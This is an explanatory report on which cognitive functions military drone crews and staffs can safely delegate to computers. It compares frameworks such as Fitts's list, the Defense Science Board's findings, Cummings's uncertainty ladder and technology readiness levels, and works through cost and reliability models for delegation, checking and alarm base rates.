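# Which cognitive functions can military operators delegate to computers?

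## What does it mean to delegate a cognitive function to a computer?

Military crews and staffs do a great deal of mental work that computers can now share, such as holding a course, noticing that an engine is failing, choosing a route and comparing plans. Each of these tasks is a cognitive function. To delegate a function is to let the machine carry it out within set limits, without a person redoing the work. The operator is the person who delegates the function, runs or supervises the system, and still answers for what it does. Drone pilots and officers on a general's planning staff are both operators.

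Delegation is narrower than automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A route planner on a pilot's console fits that definition, but a pilot who then works out the route again by hand has not delegated route-finding and has more to do than before. Once the pilot delegates it, the remaining job is what Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan's *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* calls human supervisory control, in which the operator intermittently gives the computer commands and receives feedback while the computer runs the process itself.

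American military writing usually discusses delegation to computers under the heading of "autonomy". *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, regardless of how intelligent the machine is or whether it acts unprompted. The report comes from the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. Under its definition, a planning program is autonomous even if it never acts unprompted, though it might find better routes than a human could. So is a program that maintains a vehicle's health, which might reroute signals unprompted but do so rather poorly. In either case, designers set limits on what the software may do, and people supervise it at some level.

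### One mission, many functions

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed drone that the US Air Force uses mainly to collect intelligence. According to the Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, its basic crew is two people on the ground. A pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the weapons. They usually work from the United States and fly the drone by satellite link, while a second crew near the runway handles take-off and landing.

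Suppose an aircraft's task is to watch a road for a particular truck. Before the flight, someone must plan the route and decide what the aircraft should do if the data link fails. The aircraft then takes off, flies to the area and circles for many hours. During those hours, the crew must keep it on its path, point the camera, watch fuel and engine readings, and maintain the data link. Someone must judge whether the truck on the screen is the right one. If the weather worsens, the plan has to change. At the end, the aircraft must return and land.

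The Defense Science Board divided the work among three ranks. Vehicle and sensor operators move the vehicle, operate its sensors, communicate and monitor its status. A section or team leader above them plans and replans missions and coordinates between vehicles. The mission commander has to understand the wider situation, decide between larger plans and manage contingencies. A computer can take over or share any of these functions.

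Many cognitive functions run at the same time, so whether the Reaper is autonomous is a poor question. The autopilot can hold the orbit while the sensor operator studies the video and a planner reworks tomorrow's route by hand. This division of labour may be different an hour later, since bad weather or a shorter time to respond can make it sensible to delegate a function the crew had been performing, or to take one back.

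The division of work between operator and computer also changes over time. Pilots used to fly the Reaper's take-offs and landings by hand, but it now has software for both. Rio Rosado's *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* describes a 2021 trial in which the pilot's part was to activate a pre-planned mission profile and monitor it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, this software and the ability of one operator to control up to three aircraft let the drone use airfields that have no ground station in line of sight.

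Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, according to the Defense Science Board, the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, gathered so much data that the number of analysts sorting through it had to rise by 30%, and only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

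### Four stages and ten levels

People and computers usually share even a single function. Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The table applies these stages, in simplified form, to two parts of the Reaper mission.

| Stage | Watching the road | Landing automatically |
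|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Cameras and radar collect the picture; the sensor operator points them | Sensors on the aircraft measure its position and motion |
| Analysing it | Crew and analysts interpret the video | Software compares the aircraft's path with the planned approach |
| Choosing an action | The pilot or a commander decides whether to follow the truck | Software selects the correction, within limits fixed beforehand |
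| Carrying it out | The pilot sets new waypoints and the autopilot flies them | Software moves the controls while the pilot monitors |

In the road-watching task, machines do much of the first and last stages, and people do nearly everything in between. The same aircraft can later carry out all four stages of a landing while the pilot only watches. Readers therefore learn little from a description of a drone as "highly automated" unless they know which function and stage it refers to.

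The stages also interact, so automating the analysis can help operators choose faster but make the choice harder for them to judge. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave operators detailed, lightly filtered data. The other used graphics and a search algorithm that narrowed down the options. In preliminary trials, military personnel generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but they also felt that the graphical one left out information they needed to understand the problem fully.

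How much of a stage the computer does is usually measured on a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, then informs the person always (level 7), only on request (level 8) or only when its program calls for it (level 9). At level 10 it acts without involving anyone. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a level 5 mode, in which the operator must approve a launch, and a level 6 mode, in which the operator has about 15 seconds to stop it. Cummings and colleagues consider 15 seconds too short to identify false radar tracks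 or to check whether an aircraft is friendly.

A level of automation can be too high or too low. Cummings and colleagues write that with too much automation, operators lose skill, lose track of the situation, and struggle to take over when something unexpected defeats the software. With too little, routine tasks overload them under time pressure, and their decisions become inconsistent. The Defense Science Board objected to how the military services used the scale. Officials had treated it as a series of development goals, assigning each vehicle one level for a whole mission and aiming for the highest. Sheridan had meant it as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. The board recommended dropping levels altogether and deciding explicitly, function by function, what to give the computer. That seems right as advice to people buying drones, though the scale is still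 useful for describing one function at one stage.

### Ability, reliability, evidence and trust

Whether to delegate a function depends on what the machine can do, how reliably it does it, whether anyone has shown that reliability, and whether operators trust the machine. People often confuse these four factors, and landing is a good example of how they differ.

A film of a drone landing itself demonstrates ability, meaning that the drone can do it at least once, on that runway and in that weather. One success is little evidence of reliability, which is the share of cases in which the function does what it should under stated conditions. An aircraft that crashes on one landing in a hundred would still have about a 90% chance of completing ten demonstration landings without a crash. The conditions matter as much as the percentage, because a system can perform very well in still air and poorly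 in a crosswind.

A machine may be reliable before anyone knows it, but people need evidence of its reliability to act on it. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing* reports that trials of the Reaper's automatic take-off and landing software ended in October 2020. They included landings with the control link lost, with heavier loads and in strong crosswinds. Operational test pilots began their own trials the following February. Even if the software became no more reliable between trials, the Air Force had better grounds for using it. In the rest of this report, a function is mature when someone has shown its reliability in the conditions of its intended use well enough to justify delegation. The operator may still have duties after a mature function is delegated. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite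 in ACE Push* quotes an Air Force spokesperson as saying that the autopilot can now land the aircraft on its own, but that a human crew must still ensure safety of flight.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves, or because there is no time.

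Lee and See propose that an operator's trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches the machine's capability. Overtrust can lead to misuse, where people rely on the machine when they should not. Distrust can lead to disuse, where people reject help that would have served them. Trust also has good resolution if it changes when the machine's capability changes. A pilot who feels equally sure of the landing software in calm air and in a gale has trust with poor resolution. Finally, trust has functional specificity if it attaches to particular functions and modes, which is necessary for delegating function by function. For example, a Reaper pilot with specific trust could rely on the autopilot to hold an orbit and still doubt the software that interprets the video.

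The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a well-documented case of too much trust. On 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its watch officers thought it was. Marine Link, a shipping news site, explains how the error arose. The wire from the antenna to the GPS receiver had come loose, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position that in this case took no account of wind or current. A warning light flashed the whole time, in a chart room that the crew seldom visited at sea. Nobody died, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* to the Coast Guard put the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system first in its finding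 of probable cause, along with the cruise line's failure to train them adequately. In terms of the four stages, the failure began with gathering information. The capability of the navigation system had dropped when the wire came loose, and the officers' trust had stayed where it was. (Later experiments have studied this tendency under the name of automation bias.)

Lee and See illustrate too little trust with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Military examples are harder to identify, because an unused function does not prove that anyone distrusted it. In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, criticised the Air Force for leaving automatic landing out of its Predator budget. According to his spokesman's figures, reported in *no robot in the loop here* (2009), the service had bought 195 Predators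 since 1994 and lost 65 in serious accidents. Human error caused 36% of those losses, and about 15% of the total happened during landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Young expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to cut Predator losses by 25%.

Practical constraints would explain much of this apparent disuse, though some Air Force officers may well have distrusted automatic landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine also argued in the service's defence that no automatic landing system was then available for the Predator, and that the one on the larger Global Hawk drone was too heavy. The Air Force was under instructions to get as many surveillance aircraft as possible to the war. It had also reduced landing accidents another way, by stationing crews near the runway so that commands no longer had to travel thousands of miles to the aircraft.

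In 2012, the Defense Science Board sorted cognitive functions by asking for which ones the technology was mature enough "to support an operator confidently delegating to the computer." This question combines the maturity of the technology with the operator's trust in it.

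## How have functions been sorted into ready and not ready?

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before the Defense Science Board took up the question. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what people do better and what machines do better. The list is named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who published it. Later methods sort functions by how well a technology has been proven, or by how much uncertainty a task involves. These methods sometimes give different results for the same drone.

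### Fitts's list

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the list as a table of eight attributes. In the table, machines are better on speed, power, consistency and the number of channels of information they can handle at once, while people are better at perceiving things when conditions vary. On the other attributes, each has strengths and weaknesses. Machines recall stored material literally, while people are better at remembering principles and strategies. Machines deduce quickly and accurately but correct errors poorly, and people reason slowly from particular cases but correct errors well. Machines measure quantities well but recognise patterns badly.

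A designer can use the list by asking which attributes a function needs and giving the function to the human or the computer, whichever does better on them. Holding an orbit for many hours needs consistency, so it goes to the autopilot. Evidence on human attention supports that choice. Cummings writes that people struggle to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes and that their muscles take about half a second to respond. Recognising a truck from an odd angle needs perception under varying conditions, so it goes to the sensor operator.

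The list has lasted partly because it gives engineers a clear rule. Cummings reports that Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on human error, object that such lists encourage engineers to look for points where a machine can replace a person. The list also rates people as if they were competing machines, on power output and number of channels. It has no row for noticing that the mission no longer makes sense or for taking responsibility for the result.

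The machine column also goes out of date. In 1951 it was fair to write that machines recognise patterns badly and cope poorly with variation. Seventy-five years later, software sorts photographs and transcribes speech in many accents, and anyone using the original table would keep people on work that computers do well. The human column has barely changed in that time, so only the machine column needs constant revision.

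Even a current list comparing computers with people would not show which functions computers perform well enough to delegate. Software might find camouflaged vehicles more often than a tired analyst does and still miss half of them. It might also plan a routine supply flight slightly worse than an experienced officer would, but well enough to save the officer a morning's work.

### The Defense Science Board's framework

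The Pentagon asked the board's task force to judge which technologies were ready and to find opportunities that the military services had missed. The board responded with a framework for deciding how people and computers should share work. It also gave verdicts on particular functions, but these do not follow from the framework.

Designers using the framework examine a proposed system from three views, one of which concerns who decides. When the vehicle does more, coordination between operators, team leaders and commanders becomes more important. The board found that most automation served the lowest rank. Higher up, staffs were still matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand.

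The mission-phase view divides the work into preparation, execution and the return home. By 2012, most of the effort had gone into the parts of a mission that run to plan, such as flying between waypoints (the map positions that make up a route). Computers could also help choose limits before take-off, change the plan when the weather worsened, and sort the collected data on the way back.

The remaining view covers what a system loses elsewhere when a computer takes over part of the work. The board named five trade-offs:

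- **Optimal performance against resilience.** Software tuned to the expected mission may fail when the mission changes. Planners had expected to keep about 20 drone orbits going, commanders came to want 85 around the clock, and it became common for 170 people to support a single air patrol.
- **Efficiency against thoroughness.** A planner that saves computing time by relying on assumptions may keep to its plan after those assumptions have failed.
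- **Central against distributed control.** Several drones with more freedom can respond to local events, but people then spend more time coordinating them.
- **Local against global views.** A camera zoomed in on one truck does not show the convoy behind it, and adding cameras may only bury the crew in video.
- **Short-term against long-term goals.** A machine that handles the immediate task frees the crew to think about the mission. The board estimated that automatic take-off and landing could remove 30% of the cost of operating the Predator. A poor division of responsibility lets units pass risk and blame to one another.

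These are good questions for a drone designer. Asking them would have exposed the staffing problem early, for instance. But a designer can set all five balances sensibly and still end up with a fault detector that misses most faults.

The framework was meant to replace the ten levels of automation. The board objected that the levels were misused as development goals and that they draw attention to the computer alone. Designers who aim for a higher level may neglect the displays that let operators see what the machine is doing, and the services then hire people to compensate. A simpler objection to using the levels to sort functions is that they record only how much authority a machine has, so even a useless program can operate at level 10.

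### What the board meant by "proven"

The board sorted the functions into three groups. Automatic take-off and landing, waypoint navigation, path planning and automatic return to base after a lost link were proven, but the services used them unevenly. Fault detection, communications management, mission planning, decision support and contingency planning had been well proven in laboratories and research, but the services underused them. The technology for other functions was too immature for operators to delegate them with confidence.

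The task force's 12 members included retired generals and admirals, engineers and academics. They heard briefings, visited sites and reviewed research until October 2011. Their evidence for sorting functions into the groups varied. They could point to aircraft in service that used the software for landing and navigation, but for fault detection they cited demonstrations, including one in which a small-scale F-18 adapted to losing a wing. Such demonstrations show that software can perform a function, but the passages that judge readiness give no error rates and set no numerical threshold for a function to pass.

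Formal testing could not have supplied the missing numbers because, according to the board, no autonomous unmanned system had completed operational testing before it went into the field. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), the co-chairs' presentation of the findings, also describes conditions in the field as relatively benign. American drones had mostly flown where no enemy could challenge them in the air, so the waypoint navigation called "proven" had seldom faced an enemy trying to disrupt it.

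The board's judgement is harder to defend for the functions proven only in a laboratory, because that proof alone does not make a function mature. Some of what the board called underuse may have been ordinary caution. In the board's favour, a service must field a fault detector to learn how it performs there, and an operator can try one as an adviser long before delegating anything to it.

The board's executive summary marks the immature functions in red on a chart but doesn't list them in words. In the version of the chart that Murphy and Shields presented, the corresponding label is "open technical challenges needing investment". This is milder than calling a function immature, because a function can still need plenty of research when part of it is already good enough to delegate.

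In its prose, the board calls for research on technologies: perception, planning, learning, understanding ordinary language, and coordination among people and machines. Each of these supports many functions, so the list does not clearly show which functions to keep away from computers. The board also judged some functions to be only partly ready. It considered mission planning well proven in research, but listed as open problems how software should notice that a plan is failing and when it should consult the user. Similarly, it considered fault detection ready for single faults in a fully modelled system, but not for several faults that affect one another.

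### Sorting by uncertainty

Cummings, who spent more than a decade teaching engineers to take human operators into account, proposed a ladder that can place such a boundary. It extends a scheme that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Cummings sorts behaviour into four kinds, with uncertainty rising from one to the next:

- **Skill** is practised control with constant feedback, such as keeping an aircraft at the right height and speed. It is the best candidate for automation, provided that the sensors are reliable.
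- **Rule-following** means recognising a situation and applying a stored procedure. When an engine light comes on, the pilot finds the right page of the manual and works through it. A computer may be able to take this over if the rules are well established and tested.
- **Knowledge** means using a mental model to form a plan when no procedure quite fits. In 2009 the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust and had to choose between a nearby airport and the Hudson River. Here computers can organise and filter information.
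- **Expertise** is judgement built up by handling many different and uncertain situations. A pilot who has dealt with numerous failures has more of it than one who has flown the same number of hours without any. Cummings considered human reasoning superior here, with the computer as an aid.

The ladder improves on Fitts's list by letting the same function move between levels. Landing on a clear runway is a skill, but landing with no engine power and no runway within reach calls for knowledge or expertise. Uncertainty can also come from inside the machine. Cummings cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice made its airspeed sensors unreliable and the pilots failed to cope. A bad measurement had turned a routine task into an unfamiliar one. An engineer using the ladder therefore has to consider the sensors and surroundings before considering what the software can do.

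The ladder is an imprecise test of readiness because uncertainty has no unit of measurement, so two engineers can put the same function on different rungs. The test also risks being circular. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, seemed to some people to be reasoning from knowledge. Cummings replied that it was searching and matching patterns in a setting of low uncertainty. That may well be right, but if every task is moved to a lower rung once a computer masters it, no evidence could show that computers can perform the functions on higher rungs.

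*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) offers a reason to expect computers to stay near the bottom. It argues that machine learning does bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensor data, but not top-down reasoning, which fills the gaps from experience and expectation. A driver uses top-down reasoning to infer where the lane markings are on a snow-covered road. Machine learning needs tens of thousands of images to learn to recognize an object, and a small change can defeat it. In one experiment, four black and white stickers on a stop sign led a vision program to read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

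One of the cases in the article is a collision in Las Vegas in 2017. A lorry backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, and the lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this and no ability to reverse. Cummings concluded that even simple negotiation of this sort would stay beyond machine learning for the foreseeable future, and that combining it with hand-written rules would not help. (The missing reverse gear weakens the example a little. A person in the same vehicle would also have been stuck, though a person might have sounded the horn.)

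The categorical part of this argument no longer holds. As of late 2026, models that process both images and text can identify a stop sign half hidden by leaves and explain what a driver should do, without special training on hidden signs. General-purpose models also solve mathematical problems that had no known solution to copy. These abilities are hard to explain unless the models use context and expectation to go beyond the information they are given.

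Cummings's practical argument, that developers were confusing impressive demonstrations with maturity, has held up better. A model that can infer a hidden sign has so far shown only that it can do so. A military operator needs to know how often it succeeds through a dirty lens, in the time available, and when an enemy has chosen stickers to mislead it. General intelligence may improve the success rate, but someone still has to measure it. Her conclusion that such systems need substantial human oversight is therefore best read as a claim about missing evidence, which testing could overturn one function at a time.

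### Technology readiness levels

Governments have a standard measure of a technology's maturity, called technology readiness levels, which NASA introduced in the 1970s and the US Department of Defense later adopted. The scale has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. By level 4, a component works in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a relevant environment, and at level 7, it works in the environment where people will use it. At level 9, the finished system has succeeded on real missions.

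The step from 6 to 7 matters most for delegation. A self-driving car that copes with sunny roads in Arizona has shown itself in a relevant environment, but its owners will also drive in snow. Cummings placed self-driving cars at level 6 in 2021 for this reason. She cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal programmes and considers the risk of developing a product acceptably low from level 7 upwards. The auditors examined military programmes that had assumed their technology was at level 7 when it was at level 6, and found that 60% of the cost growth came after production began. (Cummings later treats the figure as a 60% rise in costs, which is a different claim.)

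The definitions of the levels never mention software. They were written with physical equipment in mind, and the properties of equipment are more stable than those of code. When engineers put a new laser sensor on a self-driving car, they have to recalibrate and retrain the programs that combine its data with other readings, so upgrading one part can mean that another is no longer mature. The same would apply to a new camera on a drone.

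Cummings's main example of a misleading rating is the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators grounded in 2019 after two fatal crashes. Versions of the 737 had flown for more than fifty years, so the aircraft appeared to be at level 9. She estimates that its new control software was at level 5 or 6, and argues that the aircraft was only as ready as its least ready part.

Readiness levels also omit how often a function fails, so one that succeeds on 90% of missions can reach level 9 alongside one that succeeds on 99.99%. They do not record which weather or which enemy the missions involved. They also do not cover the person at the controls, who may misread a display that worked in every test. It is still reasonable to require a high level before considering delegation.

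### Can functions be divided up at all?

Each method so far assumes that designers can separate functions and assign them one by one. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) disputes this assumption. The paper responds to the Defense Science Board's report and praises it, but the praise is not independent, because David Woods co-wrote the paper and served on the board's task force.

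Bradshaw and colleagues argue that automating one part of a job makes the people doing the rest depend on the machine's part in new ways. Suppose that software reroutes a Reaper around a storm. The pilot needs to know why the path has changed in order to judge whether the fuel will last. The sensor operator needs to know when the road they are watching will go out of view, and the commander needs a new time of return. Bradshaw and colleagues call the belief that a machine can simply take a person's place the "substitution myth".

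They also separate two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can manage without help, and self-direction, which is how much freedom people give it to do so. People may give a machine too much freedom for its abilities or too little. NASA gave its early Mars rovers too little, using a large team of engineers to manage them in detail because a failure would have been so expensive. But even a capable machine with plenty of freedom can be hard to work with if people cannot tell what it is doing or will do next. A function may therefore be a poor one to delegate even if the machine performs it reliably.

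Bradshaw and colleagues add that organisations usually use the labour a machine saves to do more work, faster. This fits the growth in demand from 20 drone orbits to 85. Their evidence comes mostly from cases and earlier reviews, and they give no measurements of how much extra work a given function creates. Cummings describes an experiment that gives some support for joint work between people and machines. One operator supervised several robots on a search task, and a highly automated system's results were up to 50% better when the operator coached it than when it was left alone.

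The objection applies much more strongly to some functions than to others. Few people need to know about each small correction an autopilot makes while circling, and the pilot can treat circling as a separate job. But several people use the results of a route planner or a program that labels vehicles to make decisions. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves accept that minimising human involvement can make sense for some factory work. So functions can still be sorted, provided the sorting covers what each one passes on to people and how well they can follow it. This holds however capable the machine becomes, because even a flawless planner would have to inform the pilot about the fuel.

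### Sorting one drone's functions

The table applies the three methods to the mission in which a Reaper watches a road for a particular truck. Neither Fitts nor Cummings classified these exact functions, so their columns are inferred from their criteria. The middle column follows the board's written findings.

| Function | Fitts's list | Defense Science Board | Cummings's ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
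| Holding the orbit | Computer, for consistency | Proven, unevenly used | Skill: automate if sensors are reliable |
| Landing in gusty wind | Divided: computer for speed, pilot for coping with variation | Landing proven, unevenly used | Skill: automate if sensors are reliable |
| Returning after a lost link | Computer, for repeating a set procedure | Proven, unevenly used | Rule: possible candidate |
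| Diagnosing an engine fault | Divided: computer reads the gauges, pilot interprets the pattern | Proven in laboratories, underused; interacting faults need research | Rule if the manual covers it, otherwise knowledge |
| Replanning around a storm | Divided: computer calculates, pilot adapts | Path planning proven; deciding when to replan needs research | Rule, but best done jointly under uncertainty |
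| Judging whether it is the right truck | Person, for perception | Works for well-specified objects in good conditions; complex scenes need research | Knowledge or expertise: person, with software to filter |

All three methods assign the orbit to the computer, and all three require a person's judgement for the truck when the scene is confusing. They differ most on the functions between these two. Landing stays with a person only under Fitts's list, which classes gusts as the sort of variation that machines can't handle. The Reaper's landing software has since passed trials in strong crosswinds, which is evidence against that classification.

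The disagreement about replanning is different. The Defense Science Board considered pathfinding a solved problem that the services had neglected. Cummings agrees that computers excel at calculating routes, but points out that the best route on the map may be useless if the software lacks a fact, such as where the enemy has moved. Both positions are compatible with a planner that proposes routes to a pilot, but they conflict when the aircraft loses its link and has to choose a route on its own.

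The engine fault is harder still. Fitts's list would leave the diagnosis to the pilot, the board wanted the services to make more use of software, and Cummings's answer depends on whether the fault is in the manual. Each could be right for some engine and some fault. None of the methods includes the figures needed to choose between them, which are how often the software misses a real fault or reports a false one, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

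## How reliable must a function be before delegating it pays?

Once we know how often a person and a computer make mistakes, and how much harm those mistakes do, we can calculate which of them should do a job. For example, suppose an officer takes 20 minutes to plan a supply route by hand, and 5% of the officer's routes turn out badly. Software plans a route at once, but 10% of its routes turn out badly. The officer makes fewer errors, but delegating may still be better because it saves the officer time, and a quick check might catch most of the software's bad routes.

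Let h be the effort of doing the work, k the effort of checking the machine's version, and C the cost of an error, all in minutes of staff time. The person gets a share p_h of cases wrong and the machine a share p_m, and a check catches a share d of the machine's errors. If we ignore the cost of repairing the errors that a check catches, the expected costs are:

- by hand: h + p_h·C
- delegated unchecked: p_m·C
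- delegated and checked: k + p_m·(1 − d)·C

Suppose that checking a route takes 5 minutes. The table gives the expected cost per route in minutes.

| Cost of a bad route | Share of bad routes the check catches | By hand | Delegated unchecked | Delegated and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 22.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 100 | 60% | 25 | 10 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 70 | 100 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 70 | 100 | 85 |

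The software is 90% reliable in every row, but each of the three options is best in at least one of them. In the last two rows, the best option depends on how well the officer checks the routes. Delegating with a check is best if the check catches more than 35% of bad routes, and planning by hand is best if it catches less. In practice, checks can catch very few errors. On the *Royal Majesty*, they caught none of the wrong positions for a day and a half.

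By the same sum, unchecked delegation beats working by hand when the software's error rate, p_m, is less than p_h + h/C. If a bad route loses 100 minutes, the software needs to be more than 75% reliable. If it loses 1,000 minutes, the software needs to be more than 93% reliable, and at 100,000 minutes it needs to be almost as reliable as the officer, who is right 95% of the time.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses the same three options in a more general model, in which a worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand and may get it wrong again. In the route example, including this repair raises the expected time for delegating with a check from 9 to 10.5 minutes when a bad route wastes 100 minutes, so delegating without a check becomes slightly faster on average. When a bad route wastes 1,000 minutes, the expected time with a check rises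 from 45 to about 49 minutes, and checking is still best.

Huang and colleagues prove that a small difference in checking ability can change whether a worker should delegate. If a bad route wastes 1,000 minutes, an officer who catches 36% of bad routes should delegate, but one who catches 34% should not. Near the break-even point, the officer loses little by choosing wrongly because both options take almost the same total time. The larger problem in their model is that the worker and the institution can bear different losses. Suppose a bad route wastes 50 minutes of the officer's own time but 1,000 minutes of the brigade's. Even an officer who is neither lazy nor mistaken about the software then does best by delegating without checking, which loses the brigade 100 minutes per route instead of 45.

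Minutes are a poor unit for some losses. A commander may refuse to accept any added risk to civilians to save staff time. The commander would then ignore the effort saved and compare only how often errors occur, and how serious they are, with and without delegation.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

In the route example, every error is equally bad. A fault detector, however, can err in two ways, by missing a real fault or by raising a false alarm about a healthy part. Designers can usually reduce misses by making the detector more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms. The number of false alarms for each real one depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often faults occur.

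Suppose an engine has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and a detector flags 95% of faults and 2% of healthy readings. In 100,000 checks, it flags 95 of the 100 faults and 1,998 of the 99,900 healthy readings, so only about 4.5% of its 2,093 alarms are real. If mechanics use the same detector only on engines they already suspect, and one in ten of those has a fault, about 84% of the alarms are real.

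Overall reliability doesn't show any of this. The detector gives the right answer in 98% of the 100,000 checks, but a broken detector that never sounds would be right in 99.9% of them. The percentage also depends on which uneventful cases the testers count. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) assessed Conflict Probe, a program that warns American air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. Its reliability was above 72% when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and below 39% when they counted none of those pairs. They suggested also looking at positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, because controllers experience it directly.

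A detector with a low positive predictive value can still be reliable enough for analysis, even if it is far too unreliable to act by itself. If a crew needs five minutes to investigate each alarm, finding one real fault with the engine detector takes about 110 minutes, which is worthwhile if the fault could bring down the aircraft. In one visual search experiment that Rein and colleagues reviewed, only 23% of an aid's alerts were real, but people still performed much better with it than without it. The engine detector should not be allowed to shut down the engine by itself, however, because it would stop about 21 healthy engines for each faulty one.

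### The 70% finding

Researchers have nevertheless looked for a minimum reliability, and they most often cite 70%. That figure comes from a 2007 review by the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, which covered experiments with diagnostic aids (systems that tell a person something may be wrong). They found that people tended to do worse with an aid below about 70% reliability than with no aid.

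Wickens and Dixon's review covered 16 studies and 35 comparisons between people working with and without an aid, by Rein and colleagues' count. In every study, people could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if it made it significantly worse and 0 if it made no clear difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. They fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

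An aid can do harm even when people are free to ignore it. One explanation, from *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, is that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has fallen below about 75%, even where they would do better without its advice. False alarms also interrupt whatever else they are doing.

Later analysis supports the 70% figure only roughly. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration with 12 studies, nine of which were in the original review. They measured the size of each benefit or harm, whereas Wickens and Dixon had recorded only whether it was statistically significant. Their line crossed from harm to benefit at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. One aid that was 67% reliable produced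 a very large improvement in a visual search task. Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm, and both came from the same research group. Without those two, the data contain no point where harm changes to benefit.

Although there are only two of these studies, the figure is worth keeping because they are relevant to the military. In both, people operated a drone or flew an aircraft, and the researchers measured their performance on a secondary task. Most of the studies that found large benefits gave people a single task, such as searching a display. When a Reaper crew has several jobs at once, its work is closer to that in the two studies.

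Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, tested aids above and below this threshold. In a flight simulation, 65 engineering students steered a cursor, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges, on which 16 faults appeared every ten minutes. One group had no alarm. The others had alarms that caught 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of the faults and gave no false alarms. Every alarm improved fault detection. But students with the worst alarm looked at the gauges about as much as those with none, and although they steered better than that group at first, the advantage disappeared as the session went on. The worst alarm helped students find faults but didn't free their attention for other tasks, which is a large part of an alarm's purpose.

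Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's judgements but an aid with 60% reliability did not. People made nearly the best possible use of the 60% aid, which deserved little weight, but fell well short of the best use of the other two. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports the same pattern from several studies, in which people relied more on better aids but by less than the improvement warranted.

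An aid that is 60% to 75% reliable is therefore of doubtful benefit to a busy operator, and the exact figure within that range matters little. The range does not apply to delegation, because in all these experiments people kept doing the task themselves with the aid. An aid that is 75% reliable may help such a person a little, but delegating the supply route unchecked required 93% reliability once a bad route meant losing 1,000 minutes.

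### Handing back doubtful cases

A single reliability figure averages easy and hard cases together. If the software also gives a confidence score for each answer, it can handle the cases with the highest scores and return the rest to a person. The share of cases it handles is called its coverage.

Suppose the route software gives 70 of every 100 routes a high confidence score, and 2% of those turn out badly. It gets about 29% of the other 30 wrong, so it is still 90% reliable overall. The officer accepts the 70 without checking and plans the 30 by hand. If a bad route wastes 1,000 minutes, the average time spent or lost per route falls to 35 minutes, compared with 45 for checking every route. But the 30 routes left to the officer are likely to be the ones people find hard. If the officer gets 10% of them wrong instead of the usual 5%, the average rises to 50 minutes, and checking every route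 is better.

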